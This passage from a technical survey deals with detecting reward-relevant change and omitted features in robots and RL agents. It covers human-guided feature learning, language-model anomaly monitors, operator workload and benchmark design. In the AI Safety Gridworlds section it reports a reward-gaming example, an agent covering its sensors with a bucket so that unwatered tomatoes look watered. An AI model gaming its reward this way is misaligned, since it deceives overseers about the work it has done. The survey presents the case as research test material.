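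Changes in wallpaper or lighting cause no false alarms with this method, because the robot lowers its confidence in its features only when a person objects to its behavior. But someone has to be watching, know about the danger and step in before the damage is done. In the user study, the researchers told participants which feature to teach, so the hardest part, identifying the missing feature, went untested. The robot's measurements also have to include the feature, without too many others. Misleading correlations made it difficult to train the network on both positions and orientations, so Bobu and colleagues gave it only one or the other, and someone had to know which was relevant.

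An extended version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also lets a person teach all the features before demonstrating the task. That way, the robot doesn't have to make a mistake first, but the person has to think of the features in advance.

### Predicting blind spots from familiar features

A robot without a heat sensor might still predict where the ground is hot, because hot ground tends to be dark and in full sun. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) relies on such correlations. In its example, a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles has no feature for ambulances, but ambulances may correlate with features it does have, such as a vehicle's size or color.

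Several real situations can look identical to an agent that lacks a feature. The agent's state is a blind spot if its chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one of them. An overseer with a fuller view of the world labels some of the agent's actions as acceptable or unacceptable. One unacceptable action proves that the state is a blind spot, but a state with only acceptable labels could still be one. If 5% of the situations behind a state are dangerous, 20 random checks have a 36% chance of missing them all. A classifier trained on these labels predicts blind spots in states the overseer never checked.

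Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this with simulated overseers in two games. In their version of FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird between pipes and receives a large penalty for flying high near copper ones, but it can't observe what the pipes are made of. The table covers the case where the overseer objects only to serious mistakes and the agent asks for help wherever the classifier predicts a blind spot.

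| How the agent learned about blind spots | Reward | Steps with a request |
|---|---|---|
| It never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Overseer demonstrates, then reviews the agent's different choices | −373 | 5% |
| Overseer demonstrates | −186 | 23% |
| Overseer watches the agent and corrects it | −125 | 14% |
| It always asks | 13 | 100% |

Corrections closed a little over half the gap between never asking and always asking. They worked best because they cover the situations the agent gets itself into, whereas a skilled demonstrator never flies high near copper. Reviewed demonstrations did worse than no help because the overseer approved the agent's choices early in the flight, when they were still harmless, and the agent then flew high without asking.

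Correlations that would mislead a learned reward are useful here, because an agent that stops on dark, sunny asphalt will often be right to stop. If the danger is unrelated to anything the agent observes, the classifier can't learn to detect it.

### Asking people which changes to ignore

People can also help by ruling features out. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this when a robot fails in a new setting. For example, a robot trained to fetch ceramic and metal mugs might crash on its way to a glass one. The user demonstrates the right behavior once, and a program searches for the smallest change to the scene that would make the robot act as the user did. If changing the glass mug to ceramic is enough, the program shows the user the result, and the user says whether the material should matter. If it shouldn't, the program copies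 the demonstration with other materials and retrains the robot on the copies.

In a study with 20 people and three simulated environments, these edited scenes made users significantly better at identifying what had confused the robot. Without them, none of five people in a pilot study had done better than chance. When the changed feature mattered to the task, such as the color of an object the robot had to fetch, users recognized this 79% of the time.

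That leaves a worrying number of errors for a detector, because many of the other answers would presumably teach the robot to ignore something relevant. The method also requires a list of features that might change and a tool to edit each one. Heat wouldn't appear on a list of colors and shapes, and if the robot delivers its parcel across hot ground, the user has no failure to explain.

### Several goals that fit the training data

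Concept extrapolation means extending the concepts an agent learned in training to a new environment. Armstrong and colleagues tested it in *CoinRun*, on levels where the coin is no longer beside the wall. Trinh and colleagues had found that detectors based on the agent's own features failed to pick out the misplaced coin. Concept extrapolation instead looks for several rewards that agree on the training levels but disagree on the new ones.

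Armstrong and colleagues used ACE, a proprietary algorithm whose details they don't publish. DivDis, an earlier method they cite, shows how such an algorithm can work. It gives one network several outputs, trains them all to fit the labeled data, and penalizes them for giving related answers on unlabeled new data. "Reached the coin" and "reached the wall" both fit the training levels, but when they give different answers on new levels, the penalty favors having one output for each. An ordinary ensemble has no such penalty, so all its members may learn "reached the wall."

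The ACE agent explored 50 of the new levels and recorded the first 50 steps in each, without receiving any reward. The algorithm produced one candidate reward for the coin and one for the right-hand end of the level. An agent that maximized the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of 50,000 further levels. Another agent maximized the coin reward, which a person chose after looking at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate. With this single bit of human feedback, it got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent.

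Unlike the standard agent, the agent with human feedback also trained for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level. This extra training could explain some of its advantage, though it was short compared with the original 200 million steps. The agent with feedback still missed the coin in 28% of levels.

An omitted feature is harder to find because there are many possible ones. The delivery robot's training data are consistent with heat being harmless and with heat being bad, so recordings from a hot district could in principle produce both candidate rewards. But the same is true of every other feature that changes there. If ten features take new values and each may be harmless or bad, 1,024 rewards fit the training data. A person could choose between them with ten yes-or-no answers, but if an algorithm proposes only two candidates, they might differ only on lighting, and the person would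 never be asked about heat. Camera images could require thousands of questions.

### Asking a language model

A language model might answer such questions instead of a person, since its training text covers much of what people care about. Elhafsi and colleagues built a driving monitor that uses an object detector to turn each camera image into phrases, such as "a traffic light on a truck". A language model then assesses whether each thing described is common on roads and whether it could make the car behave unsafely.

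This monitor caught 92% of the anomalies. When the researchers replaced the object detector's descriptions with correct ones from the simulator, it caught all of them, and its false alarms fell from 22% to 8% of ordinary observations, so most of the mistakes came from the detector. The detector sometimes reported a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. The language model also made mistakes, and reordering the phrases reversed two of its wrong answers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies the same design to several newer models, which label each scene as normal or anomalous and give a confidence score.

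The language-model monitor's judgments about which objects might confuse a robot agreed with people's, but its warnings did not predict whether the robot would fail. In block-sorting runs with a confusing object, it flagged 83% of failures and 90% of successes. With harmless objects, it flagged 15% of failures and 16% of successes. For finding omitted features, agreement with people may be more useful than predicting failure, because a robot can do damage while completing its task.

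A monitor for omitted features also has to distinguish strange scenes from dangerous ones. Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on this task in *Hazard or Anomaly?*. They used equal numbers of four kinds of picture: ordinary, strange but harmless, dangerous but unsurprising, and both strange and dangerous. The table shows the precision and recall of danger warnings from four of the models under two kinds of prompt, one that led the model through the decision in steps and one that gave it four solved examples.

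| Model | Precision, steps | Recall, steps | Precision, examples | Recall, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Mistral Large | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Ministral 14B | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Half of the pictures showed a danger, so these figures imply that Gemini 3 Flash gave false warnings on about 36% of the safe pictures when given steps and 19% when given examples. Indukuri and colleagues found that the models often mistook strangeness for danger. Stronger models have come out since and may do better. The researchers left out pictures whose labels they couldn't agree on, which probably made the test easier than real use.

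### Two detectors in sequence

Running a large model on every observation is slow, so *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) uses a fast detector to select which observations the large model examines. The detector converts a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, and compares it with embeddings from earlier trips. If the scene is less familiar than 95% of ordinary observations, the larger language model decides whether to carry on or switch to a prepared fallback plan.

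Splitting the decision in this way could solve the problem in the first delivery robot example, where any threshold that caught hot ground also flagged dusk. With a second step to filter the alarms, the designer can lower the cut-off from 9.35 to 6.25, which catches both hot ground and dusk but also flags 10% of ordinary observations. The second step receives the reason for each alarm, such as unusually dim light or unusually hot ground, and can treat the two differently.

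Sinha and colleagues tested the second step on imaginary scenarios for an air taxi, in which some anomalies were harmless and others called for a fallback. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, it chose a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. Without written reasoning, it chose one in only 65% of the dangerous cases. A small model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, barely distinguished the two, choosing a fallback in 52% of the dangerous cases and 46% of the harmless ones. In a test with a real drone flying over a cluttered floor, a keyboard set off the fast detector, and the language model correctly let the drone land.

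GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average to answer with written reasoning, so the drone has to keep its fallback plans feasible while it waits, usually by slowing down. In 500 simulated scenarios, a planner that kept them feasible always reached the fallback that the language model chose, while a planner that ignored the delay reached it 23% of the time. However, the simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds.

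Later systems try to shorten the wait. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Runwal, Gajare and colleagues compressed a vision-language model so that it could check a scene in about half a second, though one compression method cut its recall to 10.6%. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), the models anticipate possible failures during normal operation, so that the robot can plan quickly once an alarm sounds. *OLED* (2026) has a language model write rules in advance, which a second model checks while the robot works. This is like asking the designer for a list of omitted features, except that the language model writes the list. *RC-NF* (2026) presents a detector that reacts within 100 milliseconds by tracking the robot and the objects relevant to its task, so it would presumably miss damage to a vase unrelated to the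 task.

The second step can't catch a danger that the first step missed, so the choice of representation still matters. In a driving simulator, Sinha and colleagues tested a fast detector that used CLIP image embeddings. It flagged 5% of ordinary observations when earlier trips had covered the same routes, and 57% when they hadn't. If the second step dismissed nine in ten alarms on the unfamiliar routes, the car would react to about 6% of ordinary observations there but would still consult the larger model about more than half of them.

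Embeddings of text descriptions were not sensitive to how a new route looked, but a description omits whatever the object detector doesn't name. "Asphalt ahead" describes hot and cool ground equally well, so the fast detector would not flag the hot ground, and the language model would never evaluate the heat. The fast detector therefore needs something close to the raw sensor readings, and the language model needs those readings in terms it can interpret, which is easy for a temperature sensor but much harder for individual pixels.

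### The cost in human attention

All of these methods depend on an existing source of information about what matters, but they differ in what that source is and how much work they require from people.

| Method | Source of knowledge about what matters | Human effort | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | A person who corrects the robot | A correction and about ten traces per feature | Measurements that include the feature |
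| Blind-spot prediction | An overseer who can see the danger | Labels at first, then help whenever the agent asks | Familiar features that correlate with the danger |
| Edited scenes | The user | A demonstration and an answer per failure | A list of features and a tool to edit them |
| Concept extrapolation | A person who chooses between candidate rewards | One answer in CoinRun | Unlabeled data from the new environment |
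| Language model | Its training text | Writing prompts and preparing fallbacks | An accurate description of the scene |

Teaching a feature is a one-time effort, but an operator has to answer requests for help for as long as the robot works. The delivery robot raises a false alarm every 40 seconds, or 90 an hour. If a language model dismisses 90% of them, 9 remain per robot, so an operator in charge of ten robots still receives 90 an hour. At 20 seconds each, they would take up half of the operator's time.

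An operator may need more than twenty seconds to take control. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, cite experiments on highly automated river vessels that suggest takeovers will need longer than that even in simplified scenarios. In another experiment they cite, operators did worse when supervising three vessels than one. In their own system, a vision-language model chooses a cautious maneuver for a boat until the operator takes over. On 40 harbor scenes, models that answered in under 10 seconds did almost as well as slower ones at understanding the situation.

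Sinha and colleagues suggest reducing the number of queries by remembering which anomalies the language model has dismissed. Dusk might then need only one query. But if the language model once mistakenly dismissed hot asphalt, the robot would stop asking about it.

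## Benchmarks that separate harmless from reward-relevant change

Researchers tested the methods for finding omitted features on different tasks with different measures of success, so the results don't show which method best separates harmful changes from harmless ones. A common benchmark could show this, but it would need harmful and harmless changes to the same environment that are about equally easy to see. It would also need a designed reward function for the agent to optimize and an intended one that only the experimenter can see. In a simulation, the experimenter can decide what the intended reward is, whereas nobody can write it down in full for a real delivery robot.

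### Measuring the harm of a change

With both rewards written down, the experimenter can calculate how much an agent loses by following the wrong one:

loss = V(best policy for the intended reward) − V(best policy for the designed reward)

V is the total intended reward that a policy earns in the changed environment. A change is harmful if it raises the policy's loss above its level in training.

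Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 point for each step and 5 points for each square of lawn or hot ground. The true penalty for a square of lettuce is 50 points, but the designed reward subtracts only 7 because lettuce is slightly greener than a lawn. In the first three rows, the robot chooses between a 4-step route across two squares of the ground in question and an 8-step route on ordinary bare paths.

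| Situation | Route the designed reward favors | Intended reward of that route | Best available | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn at dusk | 8 steps, bare | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Hot ground | 4 steps, hot | −14 | −8 | 6 |
| Green paint | 8 steps, bare | −8 | −4 | 4 |
| One square of lettuce or two of lawn, 4 steps each | Lettuce | −54 | −14 | 40 |

The lettuce causes a loss only because the alternative route crosses a lawn. If a bare path of the same length were available, the designed reward would favor it and the loss would be zero. A benchmark therefore has to include maps on which the two rewards favor different routes.

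This loss compares the best policies for the two rewards, so it doesn't depend on the agent's skill, unlike the regret that Boult and colleagues use.

### Suites that sort changes by mechanism

Mittag and colleagues group the nine faults in OOD-RL-Bench by what they affect, such as a sensor, an engine or the physics. The table shows the best of their eight detectors for each fault. Scores from faulty flights are the positives, and scores from the same moments of clean flights are the negatives.

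| Fault in LunarLander | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Sensor readings drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 |
| Sensor readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Readings jump to a new range | Kernel density | 0.997 |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Engine repeats one action | Kernel density | 0.919 |
| Every movement is larger | PEDM | 0.927 |
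| Movements are larger only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 |
| Movements gradually get larger | PEDM | 0.869 |

PEDM, described earlier, scores errors in predicting the next state. The time-series detector summarizes recent readings with statistics such as their average and slope, and the kernel density detector estimates how common a reading was in training. Averaged over all nine faults, PEDM had the highest AUROC, followed by the time-series detector at 0.839, kernel density at 0.730 and ensemble disagreement at 0.720.

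These results can help choose a detector for a particular kind of fault, but they don't show which faults affect the reward. Mittag and colleagues added the first five faults to recordings of completed flights, so those faults could not affect the landing or its reward. A lander that had to steer by the same readings might well crash. The benchmark counts every moment after a fault begins as a positive, whether or not the fault affects the reward.

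Nasvytis and colleagues also sort anomalies by mechanism, into sensory and semantic, but they use reward to set the size of their noise. They chose three levels of random noise that reduced a trained agent's reward by about 1%, 25% and 50%. The agent acted with this noise from the start, and at a random moment the noise became correlated across time steps without getting larger. The percentages measure the reward lost to the initial noise, not to the change the detector had to find.

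The detector DEXTER extracts hundreds of statistics from a short window of readings and scores how easily random splits of the data isolate that window. It had the best AUROC in 17 of 18 tests with sensory anomalies and 11 of 12 with semantic ones. PEDM averaged only 0.59 and 0.57, because correlated noise barely affects a prediction one step ahead. DEXTER also scored 0.89 and 0.83 in an environment of pure noise with no reward. It detects changes in a signal well, but these tests did not require it to identify whether a change affected reward.

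*DEEDEE* reduces DEXTER's 794 statistics per sensor to two: the average of the window and the similarity of its latest reading to the earlier ones. It needed about 600 times less computation and was about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong alternatives. The paper concludes that many kinds of anomaly change a few simple statistics in similar ways. If so, harmless changes probably do too, and these two statistics would be poor at distinguishing dusk from hot ground.

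Another suite, *NovGrid* (2022), classifies novelties in a grid world by characteristics that matter to agents making a series of decisions. Its metrics measure how well an agent adapts, which is a different problem from deciding whether its reward still applies.

### Suites that change appearance, layout or task

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds random object colors, video backgrounds and camera positions to six simulated control tasks. These changes should not matter to the task, since the physics stays the same. Each kind of distraction has a scale from 0 to 1, which for backgrounds is how strongly the video shows through the original backdrop. Agents trained without distractions lost half their score at 0.6 for colors, 0.2 for the camera and less than 0.1 for the background.

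These changes give a reason to doubt the policy but not the reward. A benchmark that recorded only the agent's score could not distinguish a policy problem from a reward problem, which is another reason to calculate the loss from the best policies.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes broader changes to tasks for a robot arm. It describes a task by an instruction, a scene and a test of whether the robot succeeded. Changing the background, the wording of the instruction, or an object's color, texture, size or position does not affect the test. Only its task changes alter the test, by requiring the robot to handle a different object or perform a different action.

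Models that succeeded on more than 90% of attempts at the original tasks often failed completely on the altered ones. For two of the three models, moving an object by more than 0.2 units reduced success to zero. When the experimenters removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for where the bottle had been. Position changes therefore look modest but greatly reduce performance, even though the success test remains correct.

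The CoinRun levels with a misplaced coin have the same limitation. They reveal agents that learned to run to the wall, but the designed reward is still for reaching the coin, as intended.

All the suites so far use one reward function as both the designed and the intended reward. None of them can fill the omitted-feature cell, because the function's value can't change unless one of its inputs does. They also can't include cases where the designed reward is a bad guide to the intended one.

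### Suites with a second reward

*AI Safety Gridworlds* gives each environment a performance function that the agent never observes. In the box-pushing world, the visible reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly, while the hidden function also subtracts 5 points for leaving the box against a wall and 10 for leaving it in a corner. In another world, the agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered. It can make them all look watered by putting a bucket over its head, but the hidden function counts only tomatoes that are actually watered.

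These worlds fill cells that the other suites leave empty, but the agent can push the box or wear the bucket throughout training, so neither action is new in deployment. In the suite's distribution-shift world, a bridge over lava moves by one square between training and testing, but the hidden function is identical to the visible reward. The suite thus tests omitted features and distribution shift separately.

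*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* uses a similar second score. Its agents move through a grid of living cells, and the main reward does not depend on the green ones. The side-effect score measures how much the final pattern of green cells differs from the pattern that would have developed without the agent.

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) measures the trade-off between reward and a separate safety cost in first-person 3D environments. An experimenter could hide the cost from both the agent and the detector and treat it as the omitted part of the intended reward.

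The table sorts the suites by the cells from the start of the report. "Both" means that a change affects something the two rewards share. For example, running to the wall no longer earns reward under either one.

| Suite | Both | Only the designed reward's inputs | Only the intended reward | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD-RL-Bench | Engine and movement faults | None | None | Sensor faults in recordings |
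| DEXTER and DEEDEE | Disturbed dynamics | None | None | Sensor noise |
| LIBERO-PRO | Moved objects, new tasks | None | None | Colors, backgrounds, wording |
| Distracting Control Suite | None | None | None | Colors, backgrounds, camera |
| CoinRun | Misplaced coin | None | None | None |
| AI Safety Gridworlds | Moved bridge | Bucket | Box in a corner | None |
| Lavaland | None | None | Lava | None |

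Lavaland, from the inverse reward design experiments, comes closest to what is needed, because its lava is new in deployment and missing from the designed reward. But it has no harmless novelty, which is the only kind in the Distracting Control Suite. Adding a harmless change to Lavaland, such as nightfall, would improve on both benchmarks.

### Why the usual score rewards false alarms

OOD-RL-Bench and the tests of DEXTER and DEEDEE score detectors by comparing changed data with ordinary data. If a share h of the changed cases are harmful, the resulting AUROC is an average:

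AUROC = h × (harmful against ordinary) + (1 − h) × (harmless against ordinary)

Suppose 10% of the changes are harmful. Under the usual score, a detector that always notices the harmless changes but is at chance on the harmful ones gets 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95. A detector that always notices the harmful changes and can't tell the harmless ones from ordinary data gets 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is close to chance, even though it does what a designer wants.

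One of the older test suites surveyed in *DEEDEE* alters gravity in CartPole and counts the change as an anomaly. Altered gravity didn't hurt Boult and colleagues' CartPole agent, so a detector would gain points for interrupting an agent that was doing fine.

Image researchers have made a similar complaint. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how well a perfect detector of changed images would catch a classifier's mistakes. They simulated the detector using the true labels for which images had changed. In tests with new classes, it typically still missed more than 7% of the mistakes, because classifiers also get some familiar images wrong. In tests with altered brightness or blur, it rejected many correct predictions. At one level of added brightness, for instance, a classifier's accuracy was still 80%, down from 94%.

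Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors in 54 settings and found that the rankings depended on whether the monitors had to detect changed images or the model's mistakes. They recommend scoring monitors on mistakes, as *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) later did. Lee and Har took a similar approach with robots, comparing failed and successful runs on the altered LIBERO-PRO tasks.

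The corresponding score for reward-relevant change treats harmful changes as positives and harmless changes as negatives. In the delivery robot example, it reverses the usual score's ranking of representations. Suppose the shifts at dusk and on hot ground are the same as before, but every feature also fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1. The usual score treats equal numbers of readings at dusk and on hot ground as positives.

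| Features in the representation | Changed against ordinary | Hot ground against dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, greenness, heat | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Greenness, heat | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Greenness | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These are calculated values. The representation with all three features scores best on the usual measure and worst on the new one, where it does worse than guessing.

The new score isn't enough on its own, because a detector could rank hot ground above dusk and still give ordinary ground the highest score. A benchmark should also report how well the detector separates harmful changes from ordinary data, and how many harmless changes it flags when set to catch, say, 95% of the harmful ones.

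The choice of negatives can matter a great deal even when reward is not involved. One of Mittag and colleagues' detectors, which measures how quickly similar flights diverge, had an average AUROC of 0.901 when the negatives came from earlier in the same flight. Its scores tend to rise late in a flight whether or not anything is wrong. When the negatives came from the same points in clean flights, its AUROC was 0.539.

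### Matching the size of the changes

The robot's three-feature detector scores 0.25 partly because dusk is the larger change. If hot ground shifted heat by 5 units instead of 3, the same detector would score about 0.75 with no more information about batteries. If dusk and hot ground both shifted their features by 3 units, it would score exactly 0.5. Matching the sizes of the changes removes this effect, so a detector can beat 0.5 only if its features or its score are more sensitive to reward-relevant change.

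Measuring the size of a change also requires a representation, so no way of matching harmful and harmless changes is neutral. One practical option is to adjust both changes until a reference detector on raw observations distinguishes each from ordinary data equally well. OOD-RL-Bench already has adjustable severity levels. When Mittag and colleagues raised the severity of the movement fault from 0.1 to 0.8, PEDM's AUROC rose from 0.608 to 0.927. An experimenter could adjust a harmful and a harmless change until each gives an AUROC of 0.8, preferably checking the match with several reference detectors. ImageNet-OOD similarly keeps differences in style small to isolate new classes.

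### A suite with hidden features

A new suite could start as a larger version of Lavaland. The organizers would write an intended reward that depends on several features, then delete some of those features to make the designed reward. They would give the detector's builders the designed reward, the training data and every sensor reading, but not tell them which features were deleted. In deployment, each deleted feature would change on some maps, and a harmless feature would change by a matched amount on others.

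*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) shows how to score agents exactly on true reward functions that they never observe. One gives 1 point for the goal and subtracts 2 for a side effect, such as shoving a box into a corner. Another is the negative of the first, so the side effect becomes desirable. The paper uses gridworlds because they are small enough for a solver to find the best policy for each reward, which the loss formula requires.

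The organizers could use the reversed reward as a control by making two copies of every test, one in which heat matters and brightness doesn't, and one in which the reverse is true. If the builders receive the same information in both cases, a detector that scores A on the first copy must score 1 − A on the second, so it averages exactly 0.5. To do better, it needs information about what people want, such as a correction, an answer to a question or a label.

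The suite would therefore have to supply that information and count how much each detector used. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tests agents that receive very little of this information. It reuses five of the older gridworlds and adds text versions set in ordinary office work, such as migrating a database or handling support tickets. The descriptions never mention safety or the hidden reward. In one world, an item described only as worth 5 points makes 90% of the agent's later actions random, and the agent has to learn from experience to avoid it.

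Swapped copies would be unfair to detectors that use a language model. The model's training text may include the fact that heat damages batteries, and a copy in which brightness damages them instead would penalize the detector for relying on that fact. The organizers could leave the sensors unnamed in swapped copies and keep a separate track with named sensors and realistic consequences. That track would need new scenarios regularly, since the old ones may be in language models' training text.

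### Harms that nobody listed

These benchmarks are limited because their organizers also have to think of the omitted features. Boult and colleagues argue that any theory that generates novelties from a list must be incomplete, because the list and its combinations form a closed world. *AI Safety Gridworlds* acknowledges that each of its hidden functions fits one environment and may not generalize to others. A detector could therefore catch every harm in the suite and still miss harms outside it.

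Hidden features make this less serious because they test whether a detector can find harms its builders didn't list. The organizers' list can then serve as a sample for estimating the detector's miss rate. If a detector catches all 20 independently chosen features, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. If it catches all 100 in a larger set, the limit falls to about 3%. But these limits apply only to features like the ones the organizers chose, and benchmark writers probably choose harms that are easy to imagine.

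Records of real failures would be a better source. Boult and colleagues point out that nobody can know the risk of an unknown item in advance, but an evaluator can assign regret afterward. Organizers could collect cases in which a deployed system caused damage its designers hadn't considered, rebuild each one in simulation, and give the builders only what the designers knew at the time. Such a suite would still leave out harms that haven't happened yet or that nobody noticed, but its contents wouldn't depend on what the organizers could imagine.
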